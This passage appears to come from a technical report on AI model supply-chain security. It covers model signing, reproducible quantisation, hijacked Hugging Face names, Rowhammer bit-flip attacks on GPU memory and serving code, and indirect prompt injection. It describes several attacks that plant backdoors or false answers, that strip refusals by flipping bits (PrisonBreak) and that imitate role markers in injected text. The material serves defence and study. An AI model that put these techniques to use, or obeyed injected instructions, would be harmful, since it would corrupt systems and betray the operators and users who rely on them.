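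Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones doesn't generally explain what a change does. The ROME case is unusually easy because the method leaves a known pattern and the defender can guess the subject. A list of 119,300 altered weights from an edit by Astra would show that somebody had changed the model, but not which word sets off the backdoor.

Legitimate changes can also hide malicious ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on clean news articles, more than 99.99% of its weights changed. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base would therefore show differences almost everywhere, whether or not the model contained a backdoor. The number of changed weights doesn't indicate how dangerous the changes are either, since this harmless training changed thousands of times as many weights as Astra's backdoor did.

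Quantisation causes the same problem for the firm that runs Assistant-7B, but the firm can repeat that step by downloading the developer's original and quantising it with the tool, version and settings the volunteer claims to have used. If the resulting tensors match the volunteer's exactly, the volunteer didn't edit the weights. A mismatch may come from an edit or just from a different version of the tool. The firm doesn't have to find out which, because it can run its own quantised copy instead. That copy would still contain any backdoor the developer put in the original.

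## What a signature on a model proves

If the firm quantises Assistant-7B itself, it first has to download the developer's original files and check that nobody altered them on the way. A digital signature can show this because it ties an exact set of files to whoever signed them, but it doesn't show that the files are safe to use.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always has the same hash, changing one byte produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has the correct hash of a model can therefore check whether a copy from any source is identical to the original.

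A hash doesn't show who made the file, though. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can probably also replace the hash next to it. To guard against this, the publisher uses a private key to calculate a signature from the hash, and users check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different hash. Users still have to get the public key, or some other proof of the publisher's identity, from a source the attacker doesn't control.

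### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A model often consists of many files, so the publisher needs a way to sign them as a unit. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing software hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, called a detached bundle. Signing doesn't change the model files, so the same method works for safetensors, GGUF and pickle.

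Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the bundle's three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written in a standard format for claims about software. An envelope around the manifest adds the signature, and the outer layer adds the public key or certificate needed to check it.

To verify a model, the user tells the software which key or identity to expect. The software checks that the signature on the manifest belongs to that signer, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Naming the expected signer is essential because anyone can sign a model. The altered model in PoisonGPT, for example, could have carried a valid signature in the name of "EleuterAI".

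Signing each file separately would be simpler but less secure. Red Hat points out that users could then combine signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old template. The manifest prevents this but still keeps a separate hash for each file. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), this lets software hash several files at once and users check only the files they need.

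### What happens when a file changes

Suppose the developer signs a repository containing the weights, configuration and chat template of Assistant-7B. An attacker then changes one byte of the template. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| `config.json` | a904… | a904… |
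| `chat_template.jinja` | 3fd2… | e85b… |

Verification fails because of the last row, even though all 14 gigabytes of weights are intact. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. In a similar demonstration, Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite model and deleted its configuration file, and the software reported a signature mismatch.

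The developer's signature also doesn't cover a quantised copy of the model. The volunteer's tool produces a GGUF file with different weights, and its hash isn't in the developer's manifest. CoSAI recommends that anyone who quantises, fine-tunes or otherwise transforms a model sign the result. The firm could use the volunteer's signature to check who published the GGUF file, but not whether the volunteer had started from the developer's weights or added a backdoor.

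### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A publisher can use one private key for years. Users then need only one public key or certificate to check every release, but anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models until the publisher discovers the theft and warns users.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets people sign models without long-lived keys. The signer, either a person or an automated training system, proves their identity through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log, where entries can be added but not changed. The log entry lets users verify the model long after the certificate expires.

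Sigstore can't stop an attacker who takes over a signer's account from signing a model, because the attacker can log in and get a valid certificate. But the signature leaves an entry in Sigstore's log, as it does when an employee secretly signs a model in the company's name. Someone has to look for these entries, and securesign's *Model Transparency*, a guide to the signing software, advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity. Even if someone spots the misuse quickly, a firm may have already loaded the model.

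### Source review, reproducible builds and training

A signature on a model proves who made a claim about it, and the user has to decide whether to believe the signer. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (these are the exact files), provenance (a certain process made them from certain inputs) and other properties, such as a test score. A signed model can still be unsafe, just as malware can have a valid signature.

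Users can verify more about open-source software because reviewers can read the source code and compile it themselves. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, a matching result shows that the published program came from the code they read. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release passed such a test.

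A model has no source code that explains its behaviour the way a program's source code does. The closest equivalent is the training data and code, but many developers don't publish their data. Even a reviewer with all of it would struggle to spot 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens, and that number was enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Provenance records can supply part of the missing evidence. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for software supply chains, includes records of how a program was built. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), these records identify the source repository and build environment but not how the program got from there to the user. A similar record for a model could list its datasets, training code and starting weights. If a dataset was later found to be poisoned, investigators could use these records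 to find the models trained on it. The OMS format has room for this information, but its developers had only planned support for it when they introduced the format in 2025.

A provenance record is only as reliable as whoever made it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) mentions a research system called Atlas that records a model's full history using public logs and trusted hardware. Such hardware can sign a statement that a particular program ran on particular inputs, which is better evidence than the developer's word but doesn't show that the inputs were harmless.

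Repeating the training would be a more direct check, but for a large model it could take as much computation as the original run. The result might also differ, because small rounding differences between computers can build up over many training steps. Proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires less computation. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and the verifier repeats only some of the steps between them. But the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and later researchers exploited this tolerance to forge training records. Users of large models are therefore still far from being able to check weights against the training that supposedly produced them, as Debian's users can check packages against their source code through reproducible builds.

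### Repeating the quantisation

Quantisation is much easier to repeat than training. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see how well it could be repeated in practice. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. But none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the quantisation program, so none provided everything needed for an independent check. GGUF has no standard field for this information.

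These settings matter because a computer can calculate a × b + c in two ways. It can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or round only once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 by the first method, because the product rounds to 1.51, and 0.0029 by the second. A difference this small can make the quantisation program pick a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored values.

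Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that published unusually detailed information. Using only the information on the model pages, they succeeded with one. After they matched the arithmetic setting and the format of each tensor, they recreated the weights exactly in seven of the eight files on an x86 processor and in five on an ARM processor.

Calibration data records how much each weight matters on a sample text. When the same text was run through one of the models to recreate this data, none of the 186 sets of values matched the original exactly, and quantising with the recreated data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Anyone who wants others to check a quantised model therefore has to publish the calibration file as well as the text.

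A single compiler setting solves much of the problem. It made the results identical across the two types of computer for all four formats in the main test, with no measurable loss of quality. It was still not the default in llama.cpp in September 2026.

Accepting weights that only nearly match the signed ones would be risky. Liu and Tsai changed the weights for a single word so slightly that their statistical tests couldn't distinguish the changes from ordinary rounding differences. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts.

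Checking a random sample of the weights isn't a good substitute either. Assistant-7B has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker alters 10 blocks and the firm recalculates a random 1% of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

Recalculating every block would reveal any change, provided honest quantisation always gives the same result. Even an exact match wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the developer designed to appear after quantisation.

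### Valid signatures on the wrong model

An honest signer can sign a harmful model by mistake. For example, the developer of Assistant-7B may have started from a base model with a hidden backdoor. Someone inside the company could also alter the weights between training and signing, so CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, note that model hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training. A signature added during upload doesn't show this either.

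An old signature also remains valid after the publisher fixes a problem. Suppose version 1.0 of Assistant-7B has a flawed chat template and version 1.1 corrects it. An attacker who controls a mirror can keep offering version 1.0 with its genuine signature, and verification will succeed.

Kliukovkin proposes digest pinning as a defence. The operator specifies the expected hash in the deployment settings, and the software rejects any file that doesn't match. If the firm has pinned version 1.1, the mirror can't make the software load version 1.0. But the operator has to update the hash with every release, and a firm that forgets will stay on the old version even if nobody attacks it.

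### Unsigned files and late changes

Some publishers sign only part of a release, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds against such releases because templates and metadata can change after signing. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack. The paper reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this, since they treat templates and configuration files as freely editable.

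A signature on every file in a repository still doesn't cover code loaded from elsewhere. The configuration flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, let a model's settings point to a second repository whose code would run. If a developer had unknowingly signed such a configuration, the signature would have stayed valid no matter what the attacker later put in the second repository.

Verification software can also skip files on purpose. IBM's instructions for verifying Granite models exclude `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which is reasonable because these contain version-control data rather than parts of the model. But users should check that an exclusion list doesn't include anything the loader reads.

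Files can change after a successful check, too. Kliukovkin works on KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of servers, and has proposed that it verify each model when a service starts. After that check, a malicious program in the same service could alter the files if it had access to their storage. If only the main program restarted, it would reload the files without another check. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it from disk, which leaves less time for tampering but doesn't protect the copy in memory afterwards.

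Repeated checks take time because the software has to read every byte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on an ordinary processor is too slow for checks at every stage of a large model's life, and proposes using graphics processors. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate check afterwards adds up to 53%. However, checking during the download leaves more time for someone to change the files before they are loaded.

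### Abandoned account names

Many programs download a model from Hugging Face by its full name, which consists of an account name and a title. In 2025, Unit 42 showed that after an owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name. An attacker who does so and uploads a model with the old title can deliver it to every program that still uses the full name.

If the original model has disappeared, its users will probably notice because their downloads fail. A transfer to another organisation is harder to spot, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and programs keep working. If the original organisation then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirection stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model, possibly without any interruption.

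Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded models that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the models through the two services, they gained access to the machines running them. On Google's service, the model ran in a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be registered again. Google has scanned its catalogue daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025.

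Users can protect themselves by pinning an exact revision of the repository or keeping a checked copy in their own storage. A signature would help if the user required one from the original publisher's key or e-mail address, which the attacker who took over the account wouldn't control. It might not help if the signer were identified only by the account name on the hub, because the attacker would control that name.

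### Who signs models

Among the large distributors, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate to check a model.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub, that signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. This should make signing more common because publishers don't have to learn anything new. But anyone who hijacked an account could also get a valid signature for a malicious model. The case study calls the work an experiment, so it isn't evidence that Kaggle signs most of its models.

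Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits, the individual changes to a repository, but publishers signed very few in 2023, the latest year with published measurements. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about 2.02 million commits from that year and found signatures on only about 1,240, less than 0.1%. Hugging Face's website marked 296 of those signatures as valid. The researchers couldn't determine why the others failed because Hugging Face didn't publish the signers' public keys.

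In the same year, 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a repository for Java software that requires signatures, were signed. Fewer than 2% were signed on each of the other three repositories in the study, which didn't require signatures. Even so, about 24% of the signatures on Maven Central were invalid, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as an expired or missing key.

The Hugging Face figures are nearly three years old and don't cover OMS signatures, which a publisher can upload as an ordinary file without support from the hub. IBM does this for its Granite models, signing them through Sigstore under a company e-mail address, but still describes the feature as experimental. No one appears to have published figures on how many other large open-weight publishers do the same, or on how often users verify the signatures.

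Verification is probably weaker than signing. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that people who deploy models still have to set up the checks themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an early version of a tool that automates the checks on server clusters and prevents a program from starting if its model fails verification. The tool checks only programs that an administrator has labelled for it, so an unlabelled program can start with an unverified model.

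## Memory protection and bit flips in loaded weights

Checking a signature before loading can't protect the copy of Assistant-7B that then stays in the server's memory for weeks. Operating system and compiler protections for running programs mainly stop attackers from making the processor run instructions of their choice, but an attacker can change a model's output just by changing some of its weights.

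### What the standard protections prevent

Programs written in C or C++ often have bugs, such as the parser bugs in llama.cpp, that let an attacker write past the end of a buffer. In the classic attack, the attacker sends input that contains machine code and is too long for its buffer. The excess overwrites a return address, the stored number that determines where the processor continues when a function ends. The processor then jumps to the attacker's machine code and runs it.

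W^X stops this attack. The input is in a writable page, so the processor won't execute it, and the program's own code is in executable pages, which the attacker can't overwrite. Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory. They overwrite the stack with a list of addresses, each pointing to a short fragment of the program that does one small thing and then returns. The processor runs these fragments in order, and every page keeps its permissions.

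Address randomisation makes such a list harder to write because it puts the program, its libraries and its data in different places each time the program starts. But one leaked address can reveal the position of a whole library. Control-flow integrity therefore adds a check before jumps whose destination the program calculates while running. The compiler works out which destinations the program's design allows, and the program stops if it is about to jump anywhere else.

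### Attacks that change only data

None of these protections checks whether a program's data is correct. Suppose a server stores each user's rights as a number, with 0 for a visitor and 1 for an administrator. An attacker who changes their own 0 to a 1 becomes an administrator, even though the server runs only its own code in an order its design allows.

*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that such attacks can do much more than change a single setting. Suppose a server handles one request on each pass through a loop and adds the size of an upload to a running total, finding both numbers through pointers. If a memory bug lets the attacker overwrite those pointers with each request, every pass adds a number at one address the attacker chooses to a number at another. Other lines in the loop may copy or compare values in the same way. The loop then works as an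 interpreter that runs the attacker's requests as a program.

Hu and colleagues examined nine real programs and found that eight contained the operations needed to simulate arbitrary computation. They confirmed that two of the eight could support Turing-complete attacks. One demonstration turned a server into a bot that carried out commands sent over the network. Another changed the permissions of memory pages, so an attack that began by corrupting data could then disable W^X protection.

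Weights can determine a computation's result without a bug, because that is their normal function. The processor never executes them as machine code, so they can stay in non-executable pages and W^X doesn't limit their effect. Address randomisation doesn't help against weights altered before loading, since the engine finds its tensors wherever they are in memory. Control-flow integrity doesn't help either, because the engine makes the same jumps whatever the weights are.

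An engine can partly protect loaded weights by having the operating system mark their pages as read-only, so that the processor blocks any program from writing to them. But the processor checks page permissions only when a program tries to write, and a hardware fault can change a stored bit without any program writing to it.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed on Intel and AMD systems that a program can corrupt data in memory by repeatedly reading from a nearby address. The memory chips, called DRAM, store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read from a row, the chip must activate it, which makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. A cell that loses enough charge changes its value.

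Memory chips refresh every row many times a second to restore its charge, so the attacker has to activate a row enough times between two refreshes to flip a bit in a nearby row. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured how many activations this takes on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics card common in workstations and cloud servers. The card refreshes each row about every 22 milliseconds and an activation takes about 45 nanoseconds, so there is time for roughly 490,000 activations in one bank, a section of a memory chip that can have only one row open at a time. The weakest cell flipped after 12,300 activations of a nearby row.

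That margin is smaller than it seems, because the chip also detects frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It appears to track 16 rows per bank, and Lin and colleagues saw no flips until they spread their accesses over at least 17 rows. With 24 rows, each received about 16,000 activations, only slightly more than the weakest cells needed to flip.

Weak cells differ from chip to chip, so an attacker first has to find them by testing memory that belongs to the attacker's own program. The attacker then has to release that memory at the right moment so that the victim's data is placed there. This is easier when the memory allocator reuses released space immediately.

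### What one bit does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on the bit's position. A 16-bit floating-point number, or FP16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Ignoring the sign, its value is:

2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction)

For 0.25, which is 2⁻², the fraction is zero and the stored exponent is 13, or 01101 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11101, which is 29, so the value becomes 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The bfloat16 format has eight exponent bits and subtracts 127 from the stored exponent instead of 15. In that format, 0.25 has a stored exponent of 125, and the same flip changes it to 253, so the value becomes 2¹²⁶.

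| Bit flipped in 0.25 | Result in FP16 | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.2502 | 0.2520 |
| Sign bit | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Top exponent bit | 16,384 | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

Most weights in most models are between −2 and 2, and the top exponent bit of any weight in that range is 0. A weak cell that lines up with that bit can therefore do great damage only if it changes from 0 to 1.

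Integer formats limit the damage from a bit flip. An 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127 however many of its bits flip. In the 4-bit format of Assistant-7B, a flip moves a weight by at most eight steps. But each block of weights shares an FP16 scale, and flipping the top exponent bit of a small scale would multiply every weight in the block by 65,536.

### GPUHammer

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues found eight weak cells in four banks of the A6000's memory and used four of them against five image classifiers that stored their weights in FP16. Two of these four cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. A single flip in one of them cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. Flips in the other two cells, which lined up with fraction bits,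 changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which moved the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. With one of the cells, only eight attempts were needed on average to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy. The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same card, with error correction turned off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, a server card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

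### Attacks on the graphics card's page tables

In 2026, three research teams used bit flips to take over the whole card instead of damaging one model. They attacked its page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each program has its own tables, so it normally can't reach another program's data. The attacker flips a bit in one of their own table entries so that the entry points to a page that holds page-table entries. The attacker's program can then edit its own translations to read and write everything in the card's memory. It can also make read-only pages writable, because each page's read-only setting is in the same tables.

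A table entry can also refer to the host computer's main memory. How much of it the attacker can reach depends on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts a device may access. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues gained access to all of the host's memory, and the slides for *GeForge* also describe reading and writing host memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *GPUThor* that both attacks require the IOMMU to be off and that this is a common default on Ubuntu Linux.

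*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the card write to some buffers that belong to NVIDIA's driver, and the driver used values from these buffers without checking them. The attacker changed one value, the number of message parts to copy into a space with room for 16, to 17. The copy then overwrote the data after that space, which let the attacker gain administrator rights on the host. The bit flip therefore led to an ordinary memory bug, which NVIDIA could fix by checking the values.

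The number of flips varies widely between attacks. GPUThor, the latest one, activates the rows next to its target far more often than the decoy rows that distract the chip's defence. Its authors compared the attacks on the A6000:

| Attack | Flips per bank | What it corrupts | Takeover of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Weights | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Page tables | With the IOMMU off |
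| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Page tables | With the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Page tables | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Page tables | With the IOMMU on |

Hu and colleagues report an average of 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer. Press accounts are harder to compare because they give totals. A report quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, gives a total of 1,171 flips for GeForge on an RTX 3060, which doesn't show how many occurred in each bank. Any of these rates can be enough, since a page-table attack may need only one flip in the right place. The number of cards affected may matter more. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards from two generations and found flips on nearly all of the A6000s.

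An attacker who controls a GPU's memory can damage a model without changing its weights. GPUBreach changed one branch instruction in the in-memory copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Accuracy fell to about 0.1% in all five image classifiers tested, and running time changed by less than 7%. Finding the right instruction among 5,436 candidates took under two hours. A check of the weights would not have detected the change, and users can't normally inspect the code on the GPU.

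### Bit flips in language models

Many papers on bit flips in language models change the weights in software instead of flipping bits in real memory. This shows how fragile a model is, but not whether an attacker could produce the same flips. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes these studies from attacks carried out in full.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, simulated a single flip in seven models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to keep the altered weight within the normal range for its layer, because a value such as 16,384 is easy to detect and may crash the program. They scored each weight as follows:

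score = (effect of a small change on the model's error) × (largest change that one flip can make within the range)

Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and one of them is 0.5. Flipping its top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping its sign bit would give −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest change a single flip can make within that range. The search then tests the 100 best-scoring flips on the model itself. In Qwen3-14B, a shortcut let it calculate scores for only 15,569 of the 14.8 billion weights.

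With weights stored in bfloat16, one flip reduced that model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 77% to zero. The other six models also fell to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers, which a user would soon notice. Models stored as 8-bit integers were somewhat more robust. When the attack could change only the integers, Gemma3-12B needed five flips on the same test.

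The same researchers present a subtler attack in *TFL* (2026). It searches for bit flips that make a model give a chosen false answer to one question, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first US president, while limiting the damage to its other answers. The search picks one bit at a time, up to 50. The result resembles a ROME edit, but the file on disk stays intact. Guo and colleagues contribute the search method and assume that an attacker could make the flips with Rowhammer.

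That assumption becomes harder to meet with each flip, because every flip needs a weak cell in the right position that changes in the right direction. If each chosen bit had a 90% chance of having a suitable cell, an attacker would have all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The attacker could search only the bits that match known weak cells, but the attack might then need more flips or work less well.

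PrisonBreak, a 2024 attack by Coalson and colleagues, removes a model's refusals. According to Guo and colleagues, fewer than 25 bit flips can make a model produce harmful content. Wang and colleagues list PrisonBreak among the attacks that researchers have carried out in full, so it is stronger evidence of a practical threat than attacks that were only simulated.

All of these attacks on weights require the attacker to know the weights to choose which bits to flip. The weights are easy to get for a public model such as Assistant-7B, but the attacker also has to know which quantised version the firm runs. GPUHammer requires less knowledge because it tries different positions until one causes damage, but it can only make a model worse.

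### Flipping a bit in the serving code

JITterFlip, published in August 2026, requires no knowledge of the model. It targets PyTorch's just-in-time compiler, which prepares an optimised version of a model's calculations and reuses it for later requests. Before each reuse, code on the host's main processor checks whether the stored version suits the request. If it doesn't, PyTorch may have to compile the model again or use a slower method.

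Each such check ends in a branch instruction. On common processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit, so a single flip can reverse a decision. If PyTorch wrongly rejects a stored version that would have worked, it still calculates the right answer, but much more slowly. Other reversed decisions stop the host from sending the graphics card the right work, and the output becomes gibberish.

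Wang and colleagues narrowed 36,861 branches down to 20 candidates for each effect. Simulated flips confirmed ten that slowed the model down and five that corrupted its output. They then carried out both attacks with Rowhammer on a real computer, using four models with roughly 4 billion to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Normal time per request | Time after one flip | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
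| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 s | 105.9 s | 125 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 s | 76.5 s | 97 times |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.73 s | 77.9 s | 106 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.05 s | 107.3 s | 103 times |

The slowed models produced exactly the same text as before. A firm that only reviewed its assistant's drafts would find nothing wrong, but might have to rent a hundred times as many servers to handle the same number of emails.

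This attack also bypasses the protections designed for code. The altered instruction is in an executable page that no program can write to, so the page still complies with W^X. Both outcomes of the branch are legitimate paths through the program, so control-flow integrity allows either one.

The attacker has to run a program on the same physical computer as the victim, and the computer's memory must be vulnerable to bit flips. Wang and colleagues carried out the full attack on only one computer, which had an older type of memory without error correction. They analysed only one version of PyTorch, and other versions have their branches in different places. The firm's copy of llama.cpp doesn't use this compiler, though it has branches of its own.

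### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair some faults. The A6000 appears to use one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. Valid combinations of data and extra bits differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the closest valid combination is still the original, so the hardware can restore it. After two flips, several valid combinations may be equally close, so the hardware can only report an error. After three flips, the closest valid combination may be a wrong one, and the hardware may flip a fourth bit to match it.

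Error correction was enough to stop GPUHammer, whose flips were all in different rows. The card reserves about 6% of its memory for the extra bits. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning tasks and a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth. Error correction is off by default on such cards, and GPUBreach reports two cloud providers that rented them out that way.

GPUThor showed that turning on error correction isn't a complete defence. Lin and colleagues caused 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks of an A6000 with error correction on. The hardware treated the triple error as a single one and altered a fourth bit without reporting a problem. An attacker could corrupt a page table this way and take over the host, even with the IOMMU on.

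Double errors were also useful to the attacker, because the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the card after detecting one, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted table in the meantime. With the IOMMU off, the attacker gained administrator rights in less than 1 millisecond. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can cause double-bit errors. Each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets it, and GPUThor produced about one an hour. At that rate, with a typical recovery time of 0.3 hours, the card would be out of service about 5.5 hours a day.

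Error correction is still worth its overhead for protecting weights. GPUThor produced about 57,000 flips in four banks of the same card (4 × 14,311) without error correction, but only one error across four banks went unreported with it. An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The attack produced no flips on the cards with newer or different memory that Lin and colleagues tested. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the same weakness in main memory with a Rowhammer attack on servers that use error-correcting memory.

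### Checking the weights while the model runs

Software can also check for altered weights while the model runs. The simplest method is to rehash the weights at intervals and compare the result with the original hash. This detects any change, including one that stays within a layer's normal range, but the model may answer many requests with altered weights before the next check. If the check reads the file on disk instead of the copy in use, it may miss changes to the weights in memory.

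LM-Fix is a tool that detects flipped weights in a running language model and restores them. Wang and colleagues tested it on a Qwen model with 600 million parameters. It found and repaired all four weight flips they introduced, but it didn't prevent either JITterFlip attack. With LM-Fix running, one flipped branch still made the model 184 times slower because the weights were intact.

They also tested FaR, which rearranges parts of a model in advance so that individual weights matter less. The unprotected model reached a set level of damage after two bit flips, and the protected one after six. FaR's developers needed 237 hours of computation to protect a model with 334 million parameters, so protecting one the size of Assistant-7B could be impractical. FaR didn't stop the branch attacks either.

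To detect a slowdown that leaves the output correct, an operator has to monitor response times or unexpected recompilation. To protect the code itself, the operator could compare the hash of its pages with a known value, or developers could make the program test important conditions twice. But these checks also end in branches, and earlier Rowhammer research on cryptographic software showed that attackers can target such branches.

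### Separating tenants and confidential computing

The firm can avoid many of these attacks by not sharing hardware with strangers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory between users so that their data is never in the same bank, which blocks GPUHammer. According to GPUBreach, it is unknown whether this also stops page-table attacks. Renting a whole server removes the co-tenant but costs more. It doesn't help if the attacker can already run a program on that server through some other weakness, since the GPUBreach attack can then give that program full control.

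The firm should also turn on the IOMMU, which defeats GDDRHammer and GeForge as published and leaves GPUBreach dependent on driver bugs. NVIDIA could make the attacks harder by keeping page tables away from users' data and randomising where data goes in the card's memory. Large allocations currently land in the same places on every run, so an attacker can reuse a map of the weak cells. Randomising these locations would extend address randomisation to physical memory, where it would protect weights as well as code.

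Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the other software on a server, including the cloud provider's own. Before the firm sends its model and data, the hardware can sign a statement listing the software that has started, a step called attestation. The firm compares the statement with the expected hashes and withholds the model's decryption key if they differ. NVIDIA's version assigns one or more whole graphics cards to a single protected machine, so another customer's data can't be in the same memory bank. This blocks GPUHammer's attack on a neighbour's model, but the effect of confidential computing on GPUBreach is also unknown.

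Attestation describes the software at the moment of measurement. If a bit flips later, the signed statement remains valid and the firm has no reason to withdraw the key. The firm still needs error-correcting memory and repeated checks of the weights and code after the model starts.

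## Prompt injection and the missing boundary between instructions and data

Suppose the firm has verified the signature on Assistant-7B, replaced the volunteer's template with its own, and confirmed that the weights in memory match the file. A stranger then sends an email containing an instruction, and the model follows it. Every check will still pass, because the attacker changed only the model's input.

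*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user types the instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides it in a web page, e-mail or document that the model processes for someone else. Indirect injection is the greater threat to the firm because it can succeed even when staff make no mistakes.

### How several authors' text becomes one sequence

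The chat template joins the operator's system message, the user's messages and any retrieved documents into one text. The engine then looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A token has the same embedding whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, an ordinary model has to infer from context whether to follow a passage as an instruction or only process it as data.

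The template's role markers are part of that context, but the model has only learned to respond to them. The engine doesn't use them to restrict what a word can do. An operating system checks permissions whenever a program tries to open a file, and refuses if the program lacks them. A model has no equivalent step, so words from a web page pass through the same layers as the operator's words and can influence every token the model writes afterwards.

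An engine can prevent forged markers by never converting text from a document into special tokens. An attacker can still imitate a marker in ordinary characters, or write in the style of a system message, and the model may treat the imitation as real.

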